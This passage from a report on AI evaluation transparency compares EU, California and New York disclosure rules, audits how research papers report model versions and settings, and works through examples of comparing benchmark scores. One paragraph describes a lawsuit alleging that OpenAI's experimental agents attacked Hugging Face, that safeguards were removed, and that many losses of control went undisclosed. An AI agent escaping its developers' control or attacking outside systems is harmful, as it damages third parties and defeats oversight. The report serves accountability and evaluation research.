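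Minor gains can add up too. If each of five successive versions scores two points higher than the one before, the fifth is 10 points above the original. The Code doesn't explicitly forbid a company from comparing each version only with the one before. But it seems to prevent this, because the reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a version that relied on the exemption may have skipped part of it.

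If a model qualifies, the company doesn't have to arrange outside evaluations for that risk or give outside evaluators free access after release. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report, though it still has to explain to the AI Office why the comparison is justified. The public may therefore learn the least about models whose safety case relies most on another model's results. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

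METR (2025) released a public-domain template for companies that want to base their safety framework on the Code. The template has sections on similarly safe models and on updating reports.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

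Every frontier developer has to give the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, along with the developer's website and a way to contact it. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million, including affiliates, also have to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can include all this in a system card.

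SB 53 doesn't explicitly require developers to state which version they tested, when they tested it or which related models they left out. It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could break that rule by presenting an early checkpoint's reassuring scores as the released model's, if the difference mattered to the risk.

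The statute doesn't define "substantially modified". A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. It must follow that framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The developer can later adopt a looser test, but it must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may have no definition to hold them to.

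New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Both laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same requirement that a framework cover when models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures".

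New York could define "substantially modified" more easily than California. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the Act. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update certain definitions in SB 53, but that phrase isn't among them.

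New York's duties apply to companies that train models. Companies that only host or build on other developers' models are exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that hosts an open-weights model at reduced precision therefore probably doesn't have to produce a report, even if its version behaves differently from the original.

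Congress could override both state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A Senate draft reported in September would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still described the federal government as grappling with these questions, and it listed the level of detail in developers' frameworks among the choices California has yet to make.

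### Three test cases

Suppose Model A is a frontier model whose developer has signed the European Code and is large enough to face the full duties in both states. The New York answers apply from January.

| Case | European Code | SB 53 and RAISE Act | What the texts leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small update under the same name | Update the Model Report at once if the change is material; otherwise it may wait for the six-month update | New report only if the change is substantial by the developer's own test | How much change is "material" or "substantial" |
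| Higher-compute mode on the same weights | Update before release if capabilities change materially | Unclear | Whether running a model differently modifies it |
| Internal model, never sold | No Model Report of its own | No public report; California gets confidential summaries | Whether it is a version of a model on sale; who counts as a "third party" |

A small update doesn't necessarily require an immediate European report, but it can affect the six-month one. The exemption for unchanged models makes no allowance for minor changes, so even a small change in capabilities removes it. The next six-month report would then have to cover the update unless another exemption applied.

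In the two states, whether an update counts as a substantial change depends on which earlier version the developer compares it with. Suppose the developer's framework treats a 10-point rise on the hazard test as substantial. Model A scored 62% at launch, and three updates take it to 66%, 70% and 74%. Each update adds only 4 points, but the third scores 12 points above the version in the published report. Neither the California statute nor the quoted New York wording specifies which comparison to use. The developer could state in its framework that it compares every update with the version in its last published report.

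An update can also bring a model under SB 53 for the first time. If the original training took 0.98 × 10²⁶ operations and an update takes another 0.03 × 10²⁶, the total of 1.01 × 10²⁶ puts the updated model over the threshold. The developer would apparently have to produce a report, however small the update was.

The European Code is much clearer about higher-compute modes, such as OpenAI's Pro modes, because it lists increased computation at the time of use as a way capabilities can change. A company that adds such a mode after launch must consider whether the change is material before selling the mode. The company could claim that the mode is similarly safe to the standard one, but the benchmark condition would be hard to meet if customers are paying for better answers.

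SB 53 can be read either way on whether adding a mode that runs several attempts and picks an answer modifies a model. A developer could argue that it hasn't modified the model if the weights are the same, and the 10²⁶ threshold counts only training compute. But the statute defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could include the software that runs the attempts and picks the answer. A developer is safest if it mentions such modes in its framework.

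An internal model doesn't need a separate European Model Report because the duty arises when a company places a model on the market. The company still has to assess the internal model's risks during development and use. If the internal model is a version of one on the market, the report on the marketed model has to describe the internal version too. Anthropic called Model 2 an exploratory version, but it's unclear under the Code whether such a model is a version of Mythos 5 or a separate model.

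Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, so use by its own staff doesn't count, and neither does giving the model to an outside organization mainly for evaluation. The statute doesn't define "third party", so it's somewhat unclear whether contractors and sister companies qualify. A large developer also has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the public might never learn that a model used only internally exists.

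### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over experimental models. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that agents running on these models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. It also alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during testing and misled the public about how closely it supervised the tests. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

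The complaint's caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither law depends on whether a model is new, substantially modified or on sale, so the case may not clarify those terms. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant per violation of the unfair competition law, plus court orders and any profits from the alleged violations. If the state wins, developers could face liability for what they tell the public about testing an internal model, even when they don't have to publish a report on it.

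The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says that the attorney general's office is also monitoring whether AI companies other than OpenAI comply with California's laws.

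## How often published evaluations state their scope

Most published evaluations do not state their full scope. The largest count comes from *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, which also proposed the VERSIO-AI checklist. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of research papers, for English-language work from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentions language models, and found 112,303 candidates. They included only papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task, such as medical diagnosis or coding, and reported a numerical result, which left 18,574.

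That is too many to read by hand, so a language model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, read every title and abstract. It marked whether each paper qualified and recorded the models tested, the settings and the kind of conclusion. It also read the full text of the 4,766 papers that had a usable PDF.

To check this approach, the two researchers separately coded a sample of 450 papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Their kappa was 0.76 on whether a paper's conclusion was about AI in general and 0.68 on which model was the main one, below the 0.80 they had set as a minimum. A paper that tests five models often has no obvious main one. They then chose the main model using a rule they had registered in advance, which picks the most capable model in each paper.

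The choice of papers is less reliable. On a sample of 150, DeepSeek's model and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on which papers to include with a kappa of only 0.41, so a different model would have chosen a noticeably different set. The search also missed papers that don't use its keywords. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that it found about 60% of the relevant papers in the two topics they checked.

### Test dates and versions

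Of 4,757 full texts, 877 (18.4%) state when the researchers ran their tests. The share was 28% in medicine and 5% in coding, and it didn't clearly rise or fall over the years. The share for all 18,574 papers is probably lower, because half of the full texts are medical, compared with a third of the whole collection. Reweighting the medical and non-medical rates to match the whole collection gives about 15%.

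Gringras and Salahshoor told the model not to count other dates, such as submission or publication dates. But their human check didn't cover test dates, so it's unclear how many the model missed.

Two reviews in which people read the papers found dates more often. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) examined 159 papers from the top tenth of medical journals. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 246 papers on radiology.

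| Review | Papers | Readers | State the version | State the test date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | 159, leading medical journals | People | 96.9% | 50.9% |
| Suh and colleagues | 246, radiology | People | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Gringras and Salahshoor, medicine only | 2,381 | Language model | No figure | 28% |
| Gringras and Salahshoor, all fields | 4,757 | Language model | No figure | 18.4% |

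Leading journals probably have stricter editors, which would explain some of the difference in how often papers give dates. The difference in how often they give versions is too large for stricter editing to explain. All 18 radiology papers in Ko and colleagues' sample gave a version, while Suh and colleagues found one in barely a quarter of theirs. The two teams share several members, so they are unlikely to have read the papers very differently.

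The two rates probably differ because the reviews counted different things. Suh and colleagues looked for the "exact version", while Ko and colleagues looked for a "version", which "GPT-4" might satisfy. If so, 96.9% is the share of papers that name a generation of models, and only the lower figure is a useful measure of whether readers could identify the snapshot. Anyone quoting a reporting rate needs to check what the reviewers accepted as an answer.

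Suh and colleagues also looked for improvement after July 25, 2024, when a reporting guideline for medical studies of language models came out. The share of papers with an exact version rose from 26.6% to 28.7%, and the share with a date fell from 37.1% to 34.4%. Neither change was statistically significant. This is a weak test of the guideline, because the review ended in December 2024 and many of the later papers must have been written before the guideline existed.

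### Settings

Among full texts that tested a model capable of reasoning, 21.2% (111 of 524) stated whether reasoning was on, compared with 2.2% of abstracts. Among full texts on models that can use tools, 5.6% stated whether the model had access to tools. Far more researchers, 71.9%, described their prompts in some form.

Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 36 of 3,052 full texts (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to their model. The share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026, so reporting may be improving.

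AI developers know more about their own tests than academics do, but they also leave out a lot. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses the STREAM standard to grade three reports from the spring of 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each chemical or biological test, the paper counts how many of the applicable criteria the report met at least partially.

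OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports met the criterion fully or partially, so each company could have improved its report considerably by copying the others. None of the three met the criterion on prompts, sampling, tools and scaffolding.

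Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so the average report was probably worse. But the companies published them before STREAM existed, so they couldn't have followed it. All three graders had helped write the standard, but they showed the companies their grades and considered any objections before finishing.

One of their examples shows that a small difference in method can hide a difference between models. On a virology test, OpenAI had o1 and o3 pick a single correct answer, and both scored 59%. When the test's makers had the models pick out every correct answer, which is harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

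The settings behind leaderboard scores are even harder to find. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a database of about 102,000 published results (101,843 in the abstract, 101,955 in the main text), covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in the database, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The temperature was missing from 93.9%, and the maximum output length from 95.6%.

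Developers did worse than outsiders on this measure. The database has results from both for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. On average, the outsiders' entries had 16.6% of the basic fields filled in, and the developers' entries had none. These fields are narrow, though, so a developer could describe its safeguards and the exact checkpoint in a system card and still score zero for leaving out the temperature. Some settings may also have been published in sources the database doesn't use.

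The 96.5% figure doesn't cover versions or test dates. The database may hide some differences between versions, because it treats "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as different names for the same model. "gpt-4-0613" is the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, and when asked whether numbers were prime, it gave answers that were nearly the opposite of the March snapshot's.

Readers can rarely check one published score against another, because 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the database have results from only one party. Of the remaining pairs, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the 5% threshold Reuel and colleagues set. In a narrower group of 181 cases where different organizations reported the same metric, 94 had scores that differed by more than that threshold.

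Some of those 94 differences are probably due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for. If two evaluators each gave the same model 200 questions drawn at random, and its true score was 62%, their results would differ by more than five points about 30% of the time. Without the settings and dates, readers can't tell these chance differences from real differences between the systems.

### Conclusions about AI in general

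Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval: 47.3% to 57.9%) draw a conclusion about AI or language models as a class, not only about the models tested.

This is a corrected figure. The raw count was about 42%, but DeepSeek's model had caught only about 75% of the class-level conclusions that the human coders found, and wrongly flagged about 5% of the other papers. If the true share is 52.5%, a reader with those error rates would flag:

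0.525 × 0.75 + 0.475 × 0.05 ≈ 0.42

The estimate also varies by coder, from 50.2% with one coder's labels to 58.6% with the other's. Gringras, one of the two coders, used a language model to settle their disagreements.

The odds that an abstract draws a class-level conclusion rise by about 23% each year, which would take a share of 50% to about 55% after one year. Human labels also show a rise, from 42.4% of papers published in 2022–2024 to 59.9% of those published in 2025–2026, so the trend doesn't seem to be an artifact of the machine coding.

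Some of these conclusions may be justified. The audit counts a claim based on 10 leading models the same way as one based on a single cheap model, so 52.5% isn't the share of abstracts that exaggerate.

### The distance to the best model

Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, to measure how far the tested models were from the best ones. The index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

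For each paper, the gap is:

gap = score of the best publicly available model on the test date − score of the best model in the paper

Epoch AI scores Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9. A paper that tested only Claude 3.7 Sonnet when Claude Opus 4.5 was the best model available would therefore have a gap of 7.9 points. Across the 12,668 papers in the audit that tested a model Epoch AI had scored, the median gap was 10.45 points. In 17% of these papers, the researchers had tested the best available model, so the gap was zero.

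The index uses each model's best result on a benchmark under any settings, so the gap measures only the choice of model. A paper that tested the best model with reasoning turned off would have a gap of zero.

The calculation needs a test date, which most papers don't give. Where it was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They also tried other delays:

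| Assumed delay from test to publication | Median gap | Average rise in the gap per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

The assumed delay matters this much because the best available model was improving by about 12.5 points a year. If the researchers ran their tests a year earlier, the models they tested should be compared with much weaker ones. The median gap is positive for every assumed delay, so the papers do lag behind, but the size of the lag depends largely on a guess about the delay.

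For the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. That is close to the figure for a 365-day delay, so 180 days may be too short. But the dated papers may also be unusual, because researchers who record their test dates may take more care in choosing a model. The full texts also include a relatively large share of papers from 2023 and 2024, and the median gap for papers published in 2024 was 2.21. Applying the 180-day rule to these 746 papers and comparing the results with those from the stated dates would help separate the two explanations.

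Using one delay for every kind of paper can also create false differences. The median gap was 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review. If preprints typically appear a month after the test, the 180-day rule compares them with models that are too old and makes their gap look too small. If journal articles take a year, the rule makes their gap look too large, so the real difference is probably smaller than 10 points.

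The rise over time is better supported than the size of the gap. The gap grows under every assumed delay, though not steadily. The median was 12.63 for papers published in 2023, fell in 2024 and was 14.01 from 2025 on. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite a separate review of 11,628 medical records by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, which measured the age of the newest model in each study at publication. That age is rising too, and measuring it doesn't require guessing when researchers ran the test.

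### Papers that say only "ChatGPT"

In 1,897 of the 12,668 papers, the main model is identified only as "ChatGPT". That could mean GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o or a newer model, depending on the date and the subscription. By default, Gringras and Salahshoor treated it as the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which makes these papers look as far behind as possible. They also tried three alternatives.

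| Treatment of "ChatGPT" | Median gap | Papers with a stronger untested sibling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023 (default) | 10.45 | 4,014 |
| A likely model for the date of the test | 9.01 | 3,145 |
| The best OpenAI model then in ChatGPT | 2.21 | 2,324 |
| Leave out papers that mention it without a version | 7.49 | 1,981 |

The 1,897 papers are only 15% of the total, but moving many of them from above the median to below it cuts the median from 10.45 to 2.21. Few of the researchers can have used the best model in ChatGPT every time, because it often required a subscription, so 2.21 is almost certainly too low.

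The default assumption is probably too harsh. Gringras and Salahshoor had the full text of 563 of these papers, and 189 of them named a specific OpenAI model. The named model was better than the assumed one in 119 papers and made no difference to the gap in the other 70. Using the named models left the overall median at 10.45, but this could hardly have moved it, because it changed fewer than 1% of the papers.

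A reader can't assume that "ChatGPT" in a 2025 paper means the newest model of the time. Among papers with tests from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, 75 named a specific model in the full text, and in 46 of those the model was older than GPT-4o. Some researchers were evidently still using GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

According to the audit, the best model tested in each of 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026 was GPT-3.5 or older, but the ambiguity affects this result too. Only 207 of those papers name such a model. Most of the others just say "ChatGPT", and the model tested in some of them may have been much newer.

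### Stronger siblings

The audit doesn't count how many papers name the models they left out, and its closest evidence is a comparison of tiers. Gringras and Salahshoor looked for papers whose best model had a lower index score than another model from the same family. The two models had to be released within 90 days of each other, and the stronger one had to be available by the time of the test. They found 4,014 such papers, with a median difference of 12.63 points.

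Gringras and Salahshoor included only papers that tested a model with a stronger sibling, so the difference had to be positive. The result doesn't show that tested models are usually weaker than their siblings. The 12.63 points measure only how much stronger the sibling was in the included cases, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge.

Even the size of the median difference depends mostly on one pair of models. In 2,588 of the 4,014 papers, the tested model was GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023 and the sibling was GPT-4 from March. Because this pair accounts for more than half of the papers, the difference between the two models, 12.63, is also the median.

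The pair only just qualifies, because the two release dates are exactly 90 days apart in Gringras and Salahshoor's data. OpenAI gives GPT-4's release date as March 14, which makes the gap 91 days. Correcting that date reduces the median to 8.54 points. The number of papers falls only from 4,014 to 3,965, so nearly all of the affected papers must have had another stronger sibling that was closer in ability.

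The result also depends on the index. On another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, the median difference is zero, and Gringras and Salahshoor don't know why so many pairs tie. On a third scale, based on votes in Chatbot Arena, the difference is about 112 points, which means users would prefer the stronger sibling roughly two times in three.

The number of papers is as uncertain as the size of the difference. It falls from 4,014 to 1,981 if papers that mention ChatGPT without a version are left out, as the last column of the table on "ChatGPT" shows. That is still a lot of papers, and none of them tested the stronger model from the same family, since the audit uses the best model in each paper.

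### What a large gap means for a finding

A large gap doesn't make a paper's findings false. If researchers tested GPT-4 in 2025 and found that it missed a third of fractures on X-rays, they may be right about GPT-4, and a hospital that still uses it should take the result seriously. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any studies on newer models, so they can't say how many of the conclusions would change.

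A general index is also only a rough guide to a particular task. A model trained for clinical work could score low overall and still do better on fractures than the highest-scoring model. Almost none of the audited papers had a specialized model as their main one, so this limitation affects the use of the index for single tasks more than it affects the median.

Gringras and Salahshoor also counted papers that had a gap of at least 12 points, had weak or undisclosed settings, and drew a conclusion about AI in general without comparing the model with people. In the four fields where they expected such a comparison, 8.9% of papers met all three criteria, but the share depends heavily on how the criteria are defined. It rises to 36.8% if either a general conclusion or a missing human comparison is enough to meet the third. If a paper must instead have all three settings problems the audit looked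 for, rather than just one, only one of 9,434 papers qualifies.

Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear difference in gap size between papers with negative conclusions about AI and papers with positive ones. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in the negative papers, with a 95% interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. If outdated models were making research misleadingly gloomy, one might expect the negative papers to have larger gaps.

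## Comparing two reports step by step

Two scores may differ because one model is better, or because of the settings, the test or chance. Most published evaluations leave out some of the facts needed to tell why. In the first four steps below, the reader marks each item as matched, mismatched or unstated.

1. **Match the identifiers.** Find the snapshot or checkpoint behind each score. Check the change logs too, since developers sometimes correct a model's name after publication.
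2. **Match the configurations.** Compare safeguards, effort, tools, scaffolding, number of attempts and serving provider.
3. **Match the dates.** Compare the test windows, and note which edition of each report the scores come from.
4. **Match the benchmark versions.** Compare the questions, the answer format and the scoring rule.
5. **List the related models each report omits.** One of them may be a fairer comparison.
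6. **Decide whether the models account for the difference.** They do if the gap is too large to come from chance and the mismatched or unstated items.
7. **Write the strongest claim that survives.** Sometimes this is only that two teams got two results under different conditions.

The configuration alone can change a score greatly. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar environments, with the benchmark's standard harness (another word for scaffolding) and 99.9% with a particularly powerful one.

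Benchmark versions are easy to overlook because the name often stays the same. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported a score of 61 on version 4.1.1 of the company's Intelligence Index. Two months later, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about 62 on version 5, 5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which scores only about 57 on that version. Subtracting the September score from the November score would give a gain of one point instead of five.

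### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, with a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath. Previous models had solved no more than 2% of the problems, according to The Decoder. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", as Candid.Technology reported. These settings let the model do a great deal of computation on each problem.

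OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI, which created the FrontierMath benchmark, published its own results two days later. The released model had solved only about 10% of the problems.

| Item | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pre-release version | Released version | Mismatched |
| Computation | "Aggressive" settings | Less than OpenAI used in December | Mismatched |
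| Scaffolding | Internal, not described | Epoch AI's own, with a Python tool | Unstated |
| Problems | 180 from the November 2024 edition, according to Epoch AI | 290 from the February 2025 edition | Mismatched |

Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's tests, so it could only suggest explanations. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three: a more powerful scaffold, more computation, and the different set of problems.

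The model had changed too. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, had tested the December version, known as o3-preview. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and indicated that customers couldn't use as much computation as o3-preview had used.

On ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview scored 76% at the lower of two compute levels, and the released o3 scored 53% at medium effort. That gap also has several possible causes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* notes that OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. OpenAI didn't train the released model directly on ARC-AGI.

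The FrontierMath gap is too large to be due to chance. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 solved, and 10% on 290 means about 29. The difference between the two rates is about four times its standard error.

The change in problems probably can't explain all of it either. If the newer set included all 180 older problems, a model that solved 45 of them and none of the other 110 would still score 15.5%. That minimum would be lower if Epoch AI had dropped many of the older problems.

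A difference in the amount of computation is most likely the main cause of the gap between the two scores. OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's, according to Business Ghana. If that score came from the same preview model with less computation, Epoch AI might have found about 10% even if OpenAI had released the preview unchanged.

Epoch AI's token limit may also have lowered o3's score. Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out of tokens. The limit is now a million tokens, so it was presumably 100,000 when Epoch AI tested o3.

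The gap shows that customers couldn't expect the released o3 to score 25% in an ordinary setup, but not that OpenAI invented its score or that o3 got worse at mathematics before release.

It also doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the test, although the company could have. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 main problems, and has the solutions to all but 50. Comparing o3's score on those 50 with its score on the rest would be a more direct check.

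- **Permitted conclusion:** The released o3 solved about 10% of 290 FrontierMath problems in Epoch AI's setup. OpenAI got over 25% from an earlier version, using more computation and apparently a different set of problems. These two results don't show how much each difference contributed.

### One right answer or all of them

Equal scores can also mislead. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, o1 and o3 tied at 59% when OpenAI asked for a single correct answer. When SecureBio, the biosecurity organization that made the test, asked for every correct answer, o3 led by 44% to 35%.

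Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its saturation point, where better models no longer get better scores. The harder format can also magnify small differences. Suppose each question has five statements, and a model has to judge all five correctly. If it judges each one independently with 81% accuracy, it gets 35% of the questions right (0.81⁵). At 85%, it gets 44%, so a four-point advantage on single statements becomes nine points on whole questions.

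Besides the change in answer format, OpenAI had used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, and a different team ran the later tests. But both models took the same version each time, so we can reasonably compare o1 with o3 within either pair of scores. If the test has about 300 questions, the nine-point gap is a little over twice its standard error and is probably real.

Comparing across the pairs would be a mistake. Someone who compared o1's 59% from OpenAI with o3's 44% from SecureBio would conclude that the newer model was 15 points worse.

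The same mistake is possible with human scores. SecureBio's experts took the harder version, so comparing their score with a model's single-answer score makes the model look better than it should. Reed and colleagues make this comparison for Gemini 2.5 Pro in one chart, but warn readers about it in the caption.

- **Permitted conclusion:** o1 and o3 scored the same on OpenAI's single-answer version of the test. o3 did better when SecureBio required every correct answer. The first result isn't evidence that the two models know equally much about virology.

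### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1

Two reports from September 2026 give scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of technical command-line tasks. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists Astra at 57.9% and Fable 5.1 at 55.8%. Anthropic had published the same 55.8% two days earlier, so OpenAI probably copied it. Anthropic also scored Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but fewer safeguards, at 60.9%. OpenAI's table has no column for Mythos 5.1.

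| Item | What the reports say | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version | Terminal-Bench 4.0 in both | Matched |
| Reasoning effort | Highest score at any effort, according to OpenAI's note on its tables | Apparently matched |
| Tester | OpenAI for Astra, Anthropic for Fable 5.1 | Mismatched |
| Safeguards | On for Fable 5.1; OpenAI doesn't say for Astra | Unstated |
| Scaffolding | OpenAI names none for this test | Unstated |
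| Test dates | OpenAI gives none | Unstated |
| Standard error | 1.6 to 2 points for Anthropic's scores; none from OpenAI | Unstated |
| Related models | OpenAI omits Mythos 5.1 and Astra Pro | Mismatched |

The missing detail about safeguards could reverse the ranking. If OpenAI tested Astra with its production safeguards on, Fable 5.1 is the fairer comparison, and Astra leads by 2.1 points. If the safeguards were off, Mythos 5.1 is the fairer comparison, and Astra trails by 3 points. OpenAI says only that it ran its GPT tests in its research environment or through its API.

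Even with that detail, the result would be close. If Astra's standard error is similar to Anthropic's, each gap is about as large as its own standard error, so chance could easily have produced either one.

- **Permitted conclusion:** OpenAI reports 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. These scores don't establish which model is better at such tasks.

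Another benchmark score in OpenAI's post also changed between editions. Forlini found that OpenAI first listed Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part, then at 78% and the next day at 83%. A later edition gives 87.8% again. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, this tier now has 43 problems, two of them public. That leaves 41 private problems, so the three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 solved. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, or 40 solved.

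Astra therefore leads in every edition, by between four and eight problems. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap of four or more problems at least one time in eight, and a gap of eight or more about one time in 50 or less. Someone who read the post on the afternoon of September 3 could have thought the evidence much stronger than someone who read it earlier that day.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the checkpoint, scaffold and run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes, but he wanted companies to report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score.

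Using one outside tester for both models removes some mismatches, but not all. On its Coding Agent Index, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 67 and Fable 5.1 70, but it ran Astra in OpenAI's Codex and Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The result is useful to someone choosing between the two coding products, but it doesn't show how the models alone compare.

The ranking can also depend on the task. When Artificial Analysis tested the companies' November models, Claude Fable 5.2 came first on the overall Intelligence Index and GPT-6.2 Astra second, but GPT-6.2 Astra did better on scientific research workflows, interactive 3D design and robotics.

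### Filling in missing information

The easiest way to deal with an unstated item is to ask the authors. Between editions of the Astra post, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an internal version of ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI explained to Forlini that the higher score reflected a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. Readers couldn't have worked that out from the table. If the authors don't reply, the reader can note that and leave the item marked as unstated.

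Published ablations, tests that change one part of a setup at a time, can sometimes put a limit on how much an unstated item could matter. One indication of the effect of Anthropic's safeguards is the 5.1-point difference between the two 5.1 models on Terminal-Bench 4.0. R&D World (2026) collected scores for the preceding pair on older tests. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but on the programming test SWE-bench Pro the scores were 80.3% and 80.0%.

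An unstated safeguard setting could therefore easily account for a three-point gap on command-line tasks, but it would be a poor explanation for a 10-point gap on SWE-bench Pro. These figures are only a rough guide to Astra, since OpenAI's safeguards may block different requests.

Arithmetic can also bound the effect of excluded tasks on a comparison. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. OpenAI noted that Fable 5.2's result excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over. Could including those nine tasks have changed the order?

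GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% in September, and OpenAI put the new version 5.2 points higher, at about 64.5%. That puts Fable 5.2 at about 59%. If the test has *N* equally weighted tasks and Fable 5.2 had scored perfectly on all nine, its average would have risen by:

9 × (100 − 59) / *N* = 369 / *N* points

If the test has at least 68 tasks, this is less than 5.5 points, so Fable 5.2 would still have been behind.

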